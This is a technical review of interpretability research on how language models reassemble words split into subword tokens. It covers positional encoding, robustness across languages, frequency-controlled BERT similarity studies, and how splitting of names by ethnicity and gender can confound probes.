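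The distance between the differing piece and the last piece matters, as well as the number of pieces. When three-piece words differed only in the middle piece, the copy closed 80% of the gap by layer 3, compared with layer 5 when they differed in the first. The middle positions pass information along to the last piece. Replacing their hidden states with those from a failing run lowered canonicity at the last piece by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each position matters for only two or three layers, and these layers are about one layer deeper for each successive position in the word.

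These delays are short for a 32-layer model. At layer 3, the model has largely assembled two-piece words but not four-piece words, so a probe there would compare words at different stages of assembly. This problem should be gone by layer 10.

As with Patchscopes, however, the layers that run after the copy can finish assembling the word, so a linear probe may not be able to read it until a later layer. This may be one reason the logit lens did best only at layer 15 in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. Also, the 80% refers to the gap between splits that work and splits that fail, so it measures delay and doesn't show how many six-piece splits fail altogether.

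### Positional encoding changes the depth

Attention alone does not account for word order, so a model needs some encoding of position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's vector. Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares so that the resulting score depends on the distance between tokens. A third scheme, ALiBi, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

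Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. They report a range of 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 for those with learned positions. For seven of the models, the table shows the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap.

| Model | Positional encoding | Layers in model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
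|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Suppose a researcher compares split and unsplit words at layer 5 in Llama 2 7B and OPT 6.7B. By that layer, Llama 2 can assemble words of up to four pieces, while OPT is still assembling words of two. Split words would probably look worse in OPT, even if both models eventually represent them equally well. Comparing layers by percentage of depth, as is common for models of different sizes, would not help because both models have 32 layers.

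It is less certain whether positional encoding causes the difference, because the study did not compare versions of the same model trained with different encodings. The two groups do overlap in size, depth, tokenizer and training data. GPT-J and GPT-Neo even share a tokenizer and a training corpus, although GPT-J is more than four times as large.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a model with learned position embeddings must first identify the preceding token, and that this takes several layers, but they did not test this. The preference for nearby tokens in GPT-2's first layer complicates the idea, though favoring nearby tokens is easier than identifying the preceding one.

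### Predicting success from an early layer

If a model assembles words this early, an early hidden state should reveal whether the assembly is working. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a very simple probe. They took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the hidden states of each group at the last piece, and used the direction from one average to the other:

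d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / ‖μ_success − μ_failure‖

A new split's score is the dot product of its hidden state and d. At layer 2 of Llama 2, this score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. With shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to chance. A direction fitted on isolated words reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across all twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context. The researchers discarded the middle 60% of splits, which made the task easier than classifying every word in a text.

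A researcher could use such a score to check whether a probe's errors fall mainly on words that the model failed to assemble, with much less compute than running Patchscopes on each word. This would work only if the direction carries over to words that the tokenizer splits naturally, which remains untested.

### From single characters back to words

To count the tokens that models recover from single characters, Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the hidden state at every character, using the input vectors, and kept the five best matches at each. With T as the set of distinct tokens in the canonical tokenization and P as the set of all matches at a given layer, the recovery score is

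R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

A token counts as recovered even if it turns up at characters that belong to another word. When the researchers accepted only matches within the token's own characters, the scores fell slightly but the pattern stayed the same. The table gives the range across four multiple-choice question sets, with each recovery score taken from the best layer.

| Model | Recovery score | Accuracy with normal tokens | Points lost with characters |
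|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 81–97% | 4–8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 85–96% | 2–9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 74–89% | 31–36 |

Llama may lose so much more accuracy than Qwen partly because it recovers many tokens too late to use them. It recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Within a model family, larger models had stronger early recovery and smaller losses. On the easiest question set, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. Mistral 7B, from another family, has a recovery curve similar to that of Qwen2.5-7B but lost 58 points.

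Yang and colleagues deleted a recovered word by removing the component along the word's output vector from the hidden states at its characters. Starting the removal in an early layer cut accuracy substantially, while starting in a late layer had little effect. This fits the idea that models use the recovered words in early layers but not in later ones. But starting earlier also means removing the component in more layers, so the two conditions differ in the amount of interference as well as its timing.

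In another test, they stopped the characters of each token from attending to one another. Doing so in just the first five layers lowered recovery in every model. For example, given "What is the capital of France?" in single characters, one model put a probability of 99.98% on "Paris". When they blocked attention only among the letters of "France", "Paris" fell to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still predicted capitals, but it could no longer reliably identify the country.

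The results above concern a word's identity. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tested an attribute directly and found the opposite effect. They trained linear probes to detect whether two English words rhyme, first with normal tokens and then with slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became b/o/y. Splitting the words raised the probes' accuracy at almost every layer. A fifth of the way into Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 85.1%, and in the middle layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B it rose from 72.4% to 83.9%.

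At the input layer of Llama 3.1, by contrast, accuracy was 72.5% with normal tokens and 56.3% with slashes. Before any attention has run, the last position contains no information about the first word, so the 72.5% must come from the second word alone. Some words were evidently more common in the rhyming pairs, and the probe could use that. The slashed version had less of this advantage but still gave higher accuracy a few layers later. Slashes also add characters to the text, so they change more than the tokenization. They did not reliably help when Liao and Shi asked the models directly whether two words rhyme.

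Liao and Shi also found that the number of syllables was easier to decode when the tokenizer's own splits matched a word's syllable boundaries. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1, the probe explained 94% of the variance in syllable count for these words, and 79% for words with poorly matching boundaries. This is weak evidence that the split affects what the model encodes about a word's sound, because the two sets contain different words. Also, a perfectly matching word has as many tokens as syllables, so the probe could have learned to count tokens.

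### Alternative splits in 27 languages

Until 2026, most evidence that models tolerate unusual splits came from English. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the prompts at random into smaller tokens than usual. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When the prompts were split into single characters, the models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

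These models had been trained to follow instructions. Versions without that training produced garbled text when the prompt was split into single characters, although the text sometimes reflected the prompt's meaning. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the untrained versions treat the strange tokens as misspellings and imitate them. Garbled output is therefore poor evidence that a model's hidden states do not represent the word.

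In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) extended the test to 27 languages and six tasks. They drew splits at random from all possible tokenizations of the prompt. The table gives the average loss relative to normal accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a loss of 25%.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
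| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama 3.1's drop in performance with random splits is about twice what Zheng and colleagues found for English, although the two studies used different benchmarks and drew splits differently. In Ghosh and Jyothi's results, English was among the most stable languages, while accuracy in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian fell more steeply as the pieces became smaller.

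Random splits usually have more tokens than canonical ones, so the loss in accuracy could come from longer input as well as from moved boundaries. To control for length, Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with at most 5% more tokens than the canonical one. On translated science questions, Qwen3's accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, but it barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) and rose slightly in French. They conclude that the loss largely persists.

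The averages over the 24 languages tested suggest a smaller share. Accuracy was 78.3% with canonical tokens, 75.5% with random splits of nearly the same length and 71.8% with random splits of any length. A little under half of the loss remained when length hardly changed. Even this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of length from that of boundary placement, since a split of nearly the same length may also move fewer boundaries.

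Ghosh and Jyothi also report that languages with higher fertility are more sensitive to being split differently. Their regressions compare questions *within* a language. Questions with more tokens per word were more likely to go wrong under a random split, but the coefficient was about eight times as large in English (−1.11) as in Basque (−0.14). These results do not establish that fertility explains the differences between languages, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate fertility from the amount of training data or from vocabulary allocation.

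A model can also look robust in some languages because its tokenizer already splits their words into tiny pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of the main analysis, including Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil, because Qwen3's tokenizer splits them almost into single characters. An average Gujarati sentence has only about 13 possible tokenizations under Qwen3, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰ under Gemma 3. Going from canonical tokens to single characters lowered Qwen3's accuracy in Gujarati by less than two points and Gemma 3's by more than ten. But Qwen3's accuracy was lower to begin with (54% against 61%), so its stability doesn't show that it handles Gujarati well.

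Ghosh and Jyothi looked at hidden states instead of answers. They took the final hidden state at the last token of a sentence and checked whether the most similar hidden state among sentences in another language belonged to the translation. Splitting the text differently lowered the success rate in all three models. The European languages with the best results under normal splitting also lost the most, Chinese, Japanese and Korean lost less, and Thai was the most sensitive. Since the text did not change, a change of tokens alone can alter the hidden state enough to affect which sentences look alike.

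### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

The main limit of canonicity is that it requires the word to also exist as a single token. "Unitarianism" and most unusual surnames have no token of their own in Llama 2, so there is no whole-word hidden state to compare them with. Busigin and Pinter point out that detokenization probably matters most for these words, and that their method cannot show whether the same two stages apply to them.

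Artificially split words are common, so the model has had many examples to learn from, which should make them easier to recover than the rare words that are split naturally. But their token sequences are unfamiliar. Llama 2 processed "northeastern" as *n, ort, he, astern* throughout its training, whereas it would rarely if ever have processed "table" as *ta, ble*. Some of the damage from an artificial split could therefore come from the unfamiliar sequence rather than from splitting itself.

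In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) split each of the 1,000 most frequent English words in 50 random ways and measured how far the hidden states of a one-billion-parameter Llama model moved from those of the intact word. Further training on word puzzles reduced this distance, especially in the deeper layers, when the splits varied randomly, but not when the puzzles used canonical tokens. The pieces contained the same letters before and after training, so at least part of the distance reflected the model's lack of practice with such splits rather than information lost in splitting.

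## Rare words compared with equally rare unsplit words

Busigin and Pinter had to leave out every word that the tokenizer always splits. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) includes such words by comparing them with different words that are about as rare but are single tokens. It uses four English models of the BERT generation, released between 2018 and 2020. These models are small and old by current standards, but few later studies have separated splitting from rarity as directly.

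### Ranking pairs of words

Garí Soler and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states rank pairs of words by similarity in the same order as WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy from general to specific. The WordNet score of two words a and b is

similarity = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

where c is the most specific category that includes both. If two words at depth 10 share a category at depth 8, their score is 16/20, or 0.8. "Accordion" and "guitar" have this score, while "tomfoolery" and "loafing" have 0.63.

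For each word, the researchers collected ten sentences from web text and ran the model on them. They averaged the hidden states over the word's pieces and then over the ten sentences. They took the cosine similarity between two words' averages as the model's similarity estimate for that pair. They then scored the estimates by their rank correlation with the WordNet scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. WordNet is an imperfect reference, as its scores for nouns correlate with human ratings at 0.55 to 0.64 in three existing datasets, so a model that reaches 0.5 is doing fairly well.

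The pairs fall into three types, depending on whether BERT's tokenizer splits neither word, one word, or both. Nouns are also separated from verbs, and words with one meaning (monosemous) from words with several (polysemous). Monosemous nouns are the largest group, with 67,500 pairs.

### Before and after matching for frequency

In the full dataset, split words tend to be rarer. Nouns with only one meaning occur about 5.6 times per million words on average in pairs without a split word, roughly 160 times as often as those in pairs where both words are split. The researchers therefore built a balanced subset from words that occur between about 0.2 and 5.6 times per million. "Oatmeal" is in this range, while "dog" is too common and "myxomatosis" too rare.

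Each cell of the table gives three correlations, for word pairs with zero, one and two split words. CharacterBERT, in the last column, is a variant of BERT that builds a single vector for each word from its letters, so it never splits a word. Its pairs are still grouped by how many of their words BERT's tokenizer splits.

| Words | BERT, all pairs | BERT, balanced | CharacterBERT, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
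| Monosemous nouns | 0.49 / 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.52 / 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Monosemous verbs | 0.43 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.39 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.32 / 0.32 |
| Polysemous nouns | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.46 / 0.40 |
| Polysemous verbs | 0.37 / 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.46 / 0.37 / 0.35 |

For monosemous nouns, balancing narrowed BERT's gap from 0.08 to 0.05 for pairs with one split word, but widened it from 0.06 to 0.08 for pairs with two. Both gaps after balancing are statistically significant. Garí Soler and colleagues conclude that splitting itself harms the representation of many words.

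The CharacterBERT column makes this conclusion less secure. CharacterBERT never splits words, yet it also does worse on the words that BERT's tokenizer splits, so those words seem to be harder for some other reason as well. Subtracting CharacterBERT's gap from BERT's leaves only 0.02 to 0.03 for monosemous nouns in the balanced data, and nothing for verbs. CharacterBERT is an imperfect control, though, because its training text only partly overlaps with BERT's.

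Leftover frequency differences could be part of the reason. Even in the balanced subset, monosemous nouns in unsplit pairs are about four times as frequent as those in pairs with two split words. But when the researchers divided each type of pair into a rarer and a more common half, the rarer half often had the better estimates. Estimates were worse when the two words of a pair differed greatly in frequency. Such differences are most common in pairs with one split word, which helps explain why balancing improved the estimates for those pairs.

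Polysemous nouns reverse the expected order, which Garí Soler and colleagues take as a sign that BERT represents the split ones better, but the evidence for this is weak. In the balanced subset, the advantage of 0.45 and 0.41 over 0.39 is not statistically significant, and CharacterBERT, which doesn't split words, shows almost the same pattern. The reversal also disappeared when the researchers replaced the WordNet scores with similarities from FastText, an older method for learning word vectors from text (0.52, 0.40 and 0.49 on all pairs). WordNet may be a poor reference for these words, because a polysemous pair gets the score of its two most similar meanings, which may not be the meanings used in the ten sentences.

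### Catching up through the layers

The correlations above come from the best layer for each type of pair. In BERT's early layers, the estimates were clearly worse for split words than for unsplit ones in every group except polysemous nouns. The estimates for split words then improved faster than those for unsplit words, which changed little. ELECTRA and XLNet, the other two models in the study, behaved similarly, while CharacterBERT's estimates were much more stable across layers. The early deficit is therefore better evidence that splitting has an effect than the gap at the best layer is, and detokenization would produce such a deficit.

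The surrounding sentence contributes to the recovery. For pairs of monosemous nouns with one split word, BERT's correlations were 0.44 in the rarer half and 0.49 in the more common half. They fell to 0.24 and 0.29 when the researchers presented each word alone. For unsplit pairs, they fell less, from 0.52 in both halves to 0.37 and 0.43. Since a piece such as *##king* occurs in many unrelated words, context probably helps the model identify the whole word.

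BERT's similarity estimates were better for monosemous words split into more pieces. For pairs of split monosemous nouns, it reached 0.37 when the two words had at most five pieces in total and 0.49 when they had more. For monosemous verbs, the figures were 0.35 and 0.51. The number of pieces made little difference for polysemous words, and results for ELECTRA and XLNet were mixed. These comparisons do not control for frequency or meaning. Long words may be more distinctive, which would make their similarities easier to estimate.

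### Splits that keep the root whole

BERT's tokenizer splits "saltshaker" into *salts, hak, er*, which leaves no piece for "shake". Garí Soler and colleagues used a database of English word structure to separate word pairs containing such a broken root from pairs with all roots intact. Correlations were higher for pairs with intact roots in 15 of 18 comparisons across BERT, ELECTRA and XLNet. For XLNet on pairs of split monosemous nouns, the correlation was 0.58 with intact roots and 0.43 with a broken root.

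CharacterBERT again helps separate the effect of the split from the effect of the words themselves. It did slightly worse on nouns with intact roots, so those nouns were not inherently easier, and the other models' advantage on them probably comes from the split. For pairs of split polysemous verbs, however, CharacterBERT's advantage for intact roots (0.54 against 0.30) was larger than BERT's (0.48 against 0.32), so that advantage seems to come from the verbs themselves.

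Other work on English has found similar results. Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Subword Tokenization*, wrote a program that labels a split as morphological if its pieces match the word's meaningful parts (*step, stones*) and as alien if they do not (*steps, tones*). They trained ALBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on tasks such as deciding whether a definition fits a word. All four models generalized worse to new words with alien splits than to those with morphological splits.

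Imposing better splits on a model that is already trained is less reliable. Garí Soler and colleagues gave BERT splits from FLOTA, a method that favors long pieces and follows word structure more closely than BERT's own tokenizer. On their similarity test, the correlation for pairs of split monosemous nouns fell from 0.43 to 0.34. FLOTA sometimes drops letters, but BERT also did worse on pairs where FLOTA dropped none, probably because BERT had never been trained on those combinations of pieces. This may also be why show|n scored so much lower than sh|own in Llama 2, although show|n separates the stem from the suffix. In *DagoBERT* (2020), by contrast, separating the correct parts with hyphens improved BERT's judgments of whether a derived word was well formed. That study trained a classifier on the new splits, whereas the similarity test involves no training.

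The problem persists in newer models, at least when they have to produce words. Many tokenizers have separate entries for a string at the start of a word and inside one, so the "likely" in "unlikely" need not be the same token as the word "likely" (Lerner and Yvon, 2025). *Unlike "Likely", "Unlike" is Unlikely*, the paper that points this out, found that language models formed some types of prefixed and suffixed words poorly. The largest models partly overcame this because their vectors for the two versions of a string were aligned, but only splitting words into morphemes brought accuracy close to perfect. The finding may not extend to languages that build words differently. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) found that in Arabic, where vowel patterns interleave with the consonants of a root, splits aligned with word structure were neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to form new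 words correctly.

### Why two split words look alike

BERT's cosine similarities were clearly higher for pairs of split words than for other pairs, even though the WordNet scores had the same distribution in all three types of pair. A value that is high for two unsplit words may be average for two split words. This would distort any study that mixes the types, but it does not affect the correlations above, which the researchers computed within each type.

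Averaging the pieces is one possible cause. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, start from the fact that all hidden states in a layer tend to share a common direction. They treat each state as that shared part plus random variation. Averaging cancels some of the variation and leaves the shared part intact, so for two unrelated sequences of m and n tokens the expected similarity is about

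cos ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the strength of the variation relative to the shared part. With ρ = 1, two single tokens have a similarity of 0.50, a single token and a three-token word 0.61, and two three-token words 0.75, whatever the words mean.

This can't be the full explanation. The formula predicts intermediate similarities for pairs with one split word, but Garí Soler and colleagues found that these pairs tended to have the lowest similarities. The pieces of a real word are also not independent of one another. And CharacterBERT, which has no pieces to average, gave high similarities to the same pairs.

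Rarity is the more likely cause in that model. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, took ten occurrences each of 39,621 words and measured how widely BERT's hidden states for each word were spread. The spread increased with word frequency (correlation 0.62). Cosine similarities were lower for frequent words even after controlling for human similarity ratings. A similar pattern exists in current models. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, inserted 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates and tested ten models, including Qwen3.6-27B. Words with more specific meanings, which are often rarer, changed less from one sentence to the next, even among words of exactly two tokens.

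In a second experiment, Garí Soler and colleagues found inflated similarities that do seem to come from splitting. The task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They trained a classifier on unsplit words, using only the cosine similarity between the two occurrences as input, and tested it on all three types.

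| Accuracy | No split word | One split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70% | 67% | 57% |
| CharacterBERT | 67% | 67% | 66% |

When both occurrences were split, BERT's similarities were so high that the classifier recognized only 18 of 97 differences in meaning. CharacterBERT's similarities stayed in the normal range. A cutoff learned from split words might have worked better, so the errors do not prove that BERT failed to distinguish the meanings. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) describes a common correction, which is to subtract the average similarity of randomly chosen words. In a layer where random words average 0.99, a similarity of 0.95 is low. For split words, the random words would have to be split in the same way.

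### From averaged pieces to the last token

The sizes of these gaps do not apply to probes that read a word's last token. Averaging a word's token vectors suits BERT, but in a left-to-right model it would mix the last token's vector with earlier ones computed without access to the whole word. XLNet is not a substitute for a left-to-right model, because it is trained to predict tokens in varying orders.

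Reading a single position can also work much worse than averaging. When Garí Soler and colleagues kept only the longest piece, BERT's correlation for pairs of split monosemous nouns dropped from 0.43 to 0.26. They did not test the last piece alone. In words without prefixes or suffixes, leaving out the last piece usually hurt results more than leaving out the first, so the last piece seems informative even in BERT.

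Cosine similarity also differs from a linear probe, which uses only a few directions in the hidden state. As with canonicity, a probe might therefore find no deficit where cosine similarity suggests one. But a probe trained mostly on unsplit words could fail on split ones because its decision boundary is in the wrong place, as the classifier for "carry" did.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the word-similarity comparison on current left-to-right models. The nearest equivalent is an experiment by Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, which makes use of the order in which BPE adds tokens. With a vocabulary limit of 32,000, the string ranked 31,990 gets its own token and the one ranked 32,010 does not, although the two are almost equally frequent. The researchers trained their own Llama-style models and fitted

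log p = f(rank) + ψW

to strings near the limit. Here p is the probability that the model gives the string in context, f is a smooth trend that absorbs the effect of frequency, and W is 1 for strings with their own token and 0 for the others. The jump at the limit, ψ, is the effect of having a token.

In a model with 57 million parameters, ψ was 2.88, which means that giving a string its own token made it roughly 17 times as probable. With 850 million parameters the factor was about 2.7, nearly the same as with 340 million, and it did not shrink during training. This is cleaner evidence that splitting has an effect than the balanced word pairs provide, but it concerns how well a model *predicts* a word. A probe reads the hidden state after the model has received the whole word, and by then the model may have compensated for the split.

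In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) ran the opposite control, varying word rarity while holding the number of tokens nearly constant. They gave Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the grammatical one received the higher probability. Replacing common words with very rare ones lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points among sentences matched for token count, so extra tokens do not explain the drop. However, matching kept only about a third of the pairs, and it equalized the token counts of whole sentences, not individual words.

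The average covers large differences between kinds of knowledge. On one set of passive sentences, accuracy fell from 80% to 66%, because the right answer depends on which verbs take an object ("readjust" does, "flounce" does not). On subject-verb agreement, which is visible in the word endings, accuracy rose by about two points. A probe for a word-specific property, such as whether a verb takes an object, could therefore do worse on rare words even if the tokenizer left them whole, while a probe for plural endings might be unaffected.

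For the rarest words, having their own token may even be a disadvantage. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared small models trained on characters, subword tokens or whole words. The whole-word model fell to chance in a test of meaning on words that occurred only once in a training text of 100 million words. It had learned its vector for each such word from a single example, whereas a subword model can use pieces that also appear in many other words.

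## Personal names, where token count tracks ethnicity and gender

Splitting can also raise a probe's accuracy for reasons unrelated to how well the model represents a word. If words with one label tend to have more tokens than words with another, a probe can predict the label from the token count. Liao and Shi's syllable probe may have done this. American first names are a clearer case, because tokenizers keep men's names and White people's names whole more often than most other names.

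### Which names get their own token

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, labeled 3,757 first names by the most common gender and ethnic group among people with each name. The table shows the percentage of names in each group that each of four tokenizers kept as a single token.

| Names | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
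| White men | 61.9 | 53.5 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| White women | 30.8 | 21.1 | 12.2 | 26.2 |
| Black men | 56.3 | 43.8 | 21.9 | 53.1 |
| Black women | 8.1 | 54.1 | 2.7 | 16.2 |
| Hispanic men | 32.9 | 24.3 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Hispanic women | 12.2 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Asian men | 33.1 | 37.6 | 19.8 | 39.2 |
| Asian women | 21.8 | 25.0 | 19.9 | 30.8 |

The GPT-2 figure for Black women's names may be a mistake. It is very different from the figures for the other models, and Wolfe and Caliskan write that White men's names had the highest rate in every model. Much of the pattern comes from how often the names appear in text. The median White man's name occurred 28,455 times in Wikipedia and the median White woman's name 5,968 times.

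An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, found that token count was linked to ethnicity and gender in 5,748 first names from US voter files. With BERT's tokenizer, White names and men's names were the most likely to be single tokens. With the BPE tokenizers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, Asian names were also often single tokens, perhaps because they are short (4.4 letters on average, compared with 6.5 for Black names).

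Current tokenizers show the same inequality. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran nearly 500,000 first names through the tokenizers of 12 models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all of them. Among 7,469 common names, the odds of being a single token in at least one tokenizer were 3.4 times as high for men's names as for women's, and 0.42 times as high for Black names as for White names.

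Those odds are adjusted for name length and for the number of Florida voters with the name, but not for how often the name appears in text. Wolfe and Caliskan's counts suggest that men's names appear in text more often than women's, so the adjusted gap may still partly reflect frequency in the tokenizer's training text.

### A gender probe that only counts tokens

Suppose a researcher tests a gender probe on 1,000 men's names and 1,000 women's names, and BERT's tokenizer splits them at the rates given above for White names.

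| | One token | Several tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Men's names | 619 | 381 |
| Women's names | 308 | 692 |

A probe that labels every whole name male and every split name female gets 619 + 692 = 1,311 names right, or 66%. With equal numbers of men's and women's names, the accuracy of this rule is

accuracy = 1/2 + (p_m − p_f) / 2

where p_m and p_f are the shares of men's and women's names that are single tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei's rates for White names are 64.8% and 35.1%, which gives 65%, although they count a name as whole if any of the 12 tokenizers keeps it whole. Only 12.1% of Black women's names meet that standard, so the same rule would tell them from White men's names with 76% accuracy.

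Even before the first layer runs, a probe at a name's last token could probably detect whether the name was split. In Nayeem and Rafiei's example, "Emily" is one token and "Emilee" is two, *Emi* and *lee*. If the tokenizer has a separate entry for *lee* inside a word, the probe can tell from that entry's embedding that the token continues a word. Token erasure may make the pieces harder to detect in later layers, but erasure at the last token could also indicate that the name was split.

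The usual comparisons would not expose this shortcut. The probe in the example correctly classifies 67% of the whole names (619 of 927) and 64% of the split ones (692 of 1,073), so a researcher might conclude that splitting has little effect on accuracy. Selectivity wouldn't expose the shortcut either, because random labels are unrelated to token count. A control probe that counted tokens would score about 50%, so selectivity would be 16 points.

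Balancing the test names would expose a gender probe that relies on token count. If a test set has equal numbers of men's and women's names at each token count, predicting gender from token count alone is exactly 50% accurate. If there are too few names for this, researchers can at least report the accuracy of a token-count baseline.

### Changing one factor at a time

An and Rudinger built a nearly balanced set of names. They sorted names into 24 combinations of two genders, four ethnic groups and three token counts (one, two or three under BERT's tokenizer), and drew up to 30 names for each combination. Two of the combinations for Asian names had fewer than 30, so the full set has 686 names.

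They then tested how a model's answers, rather than its hidden states, vary with the name. They used a version of BERT trained on Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations in which people's names should not matter. For each name, they measured how often the model chose a wrong answer that contained a given word. With "Nichelle" in the question, for example, it chose about 3% of the wrong answers containing "violent". Repeating this for 736 words gave a vector of rates for each name.

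To compare two subgroups, An and Rudinger averaged three randomly chosen vectors from each and assigned every name to the subgroup with the nearer average. If the model treats the two subgroups alike, about half of the assignments should be right. Comparing one-token and three-token names of Black women isolates the effect of token count, and comparing one-token names of Black and White women isolates the effect of ethnicity.

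For BERT, almost all comparisons gave close to 100% accuracy. The main exception was single-token names of Asian men and Asian women, which could not be told apart. Single-token names of Black and White women were perfectly separable, so ethnicity matters even when token count is fixed. Token count also mattered within the same gender and ethnic group.

The set of names does not control for frequency. Single-token names were more common in BERT's training text than split ones, so a difference between one-token and three-token names could be an effect of frequency. Comparing two-token with three-token names is better because their frequencies were similar.

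The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were in the same direction but weaker. An and Rudinger suggest that differences in tokenization and training may contribute to this. For example, BERT keeps "Nancy" as one token, while the other two models split it into *N* and *ancy*. Some subgroups were also much smaller, with only eight single-token names for Hispanic women and nine for Hispanic men, which makes differences harder to establish.

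An and Rudinger also retrained BERT on a version of Social IQa in which names of every group and token count appeared equally often. The names remained easy to separate, which suggests that the differences arise largely in the original training. BERT's answers also varied with token count, or something closely tied to it, among names of the same gender and ethnic group. The hidden states must therefore contain that information, so a probe may be able to use it too.

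### Rare names inside the model

Wolfe and Caliskan did look at hidden states. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name "Taylor", replaced it with each of their names in turn, and measured how much a name's hidden state changed from sentence to sentence:

self-similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of different sentences i and j

A self-similarity of 1 means that a name's hidden state points in the same direction whatever sentence the name appears in. Rarer names had higher self-similarity in all four models, and frequency and self-similarity correlated at −0.52 to −0.76. Names split into several tokens also had higher self-similarity than names kept whole, for example 0.84 against 0.77 in a middle layer of BERT.

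This doesn't show whether rarity or splitting is responsible, because most rare names are also split. For split names, Wolfe and Caliskan joined the vectors of all the pieces end to end, and each piece can attend to the other pieces, which stay the same in every sentence. That alone might make split names more stable. It is still unclear whether the last token is more stable on its own.

Wolfe and Caliskan found that the hidden states of rare names moved further from their initial vectors than those of common names, and concluded that the models had overfitted rare names to the few contexts in which they had occurred. But Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code for that measurement. After the correction, the link between frequency and distance from the initial vector was no longer significant. The self-similarity results did not depend on that code, but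 the overfitting explanation has lost its main evidence.

*Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) reports that in the last layer of a retrained GPT-2, the rarest names were less similar to one another than the most common names were. This is compatible with the earlier findings on self-similarity, which compares a name with itself across sentences. A rare name can be stable by that measure and still be unlike other rare names.

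### Tests on newer models

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) trained gender classifiers on the hidden states of 470 first names from the same four ethnic groups. Logistic regression reached 75% for Llama 3.1 8B, 74% for Mistral 7B, 77% for OLMo 7B and 66% for Phi-3.5-mini. Their main results include no token-count baseline. Averaging Nayeem and Rafiei's rates over the four groups gives 61% for such a baseline, so chance may be too low a standard for judging these classifiers. The 61% is a rough guide because the names and tokenizers differ.

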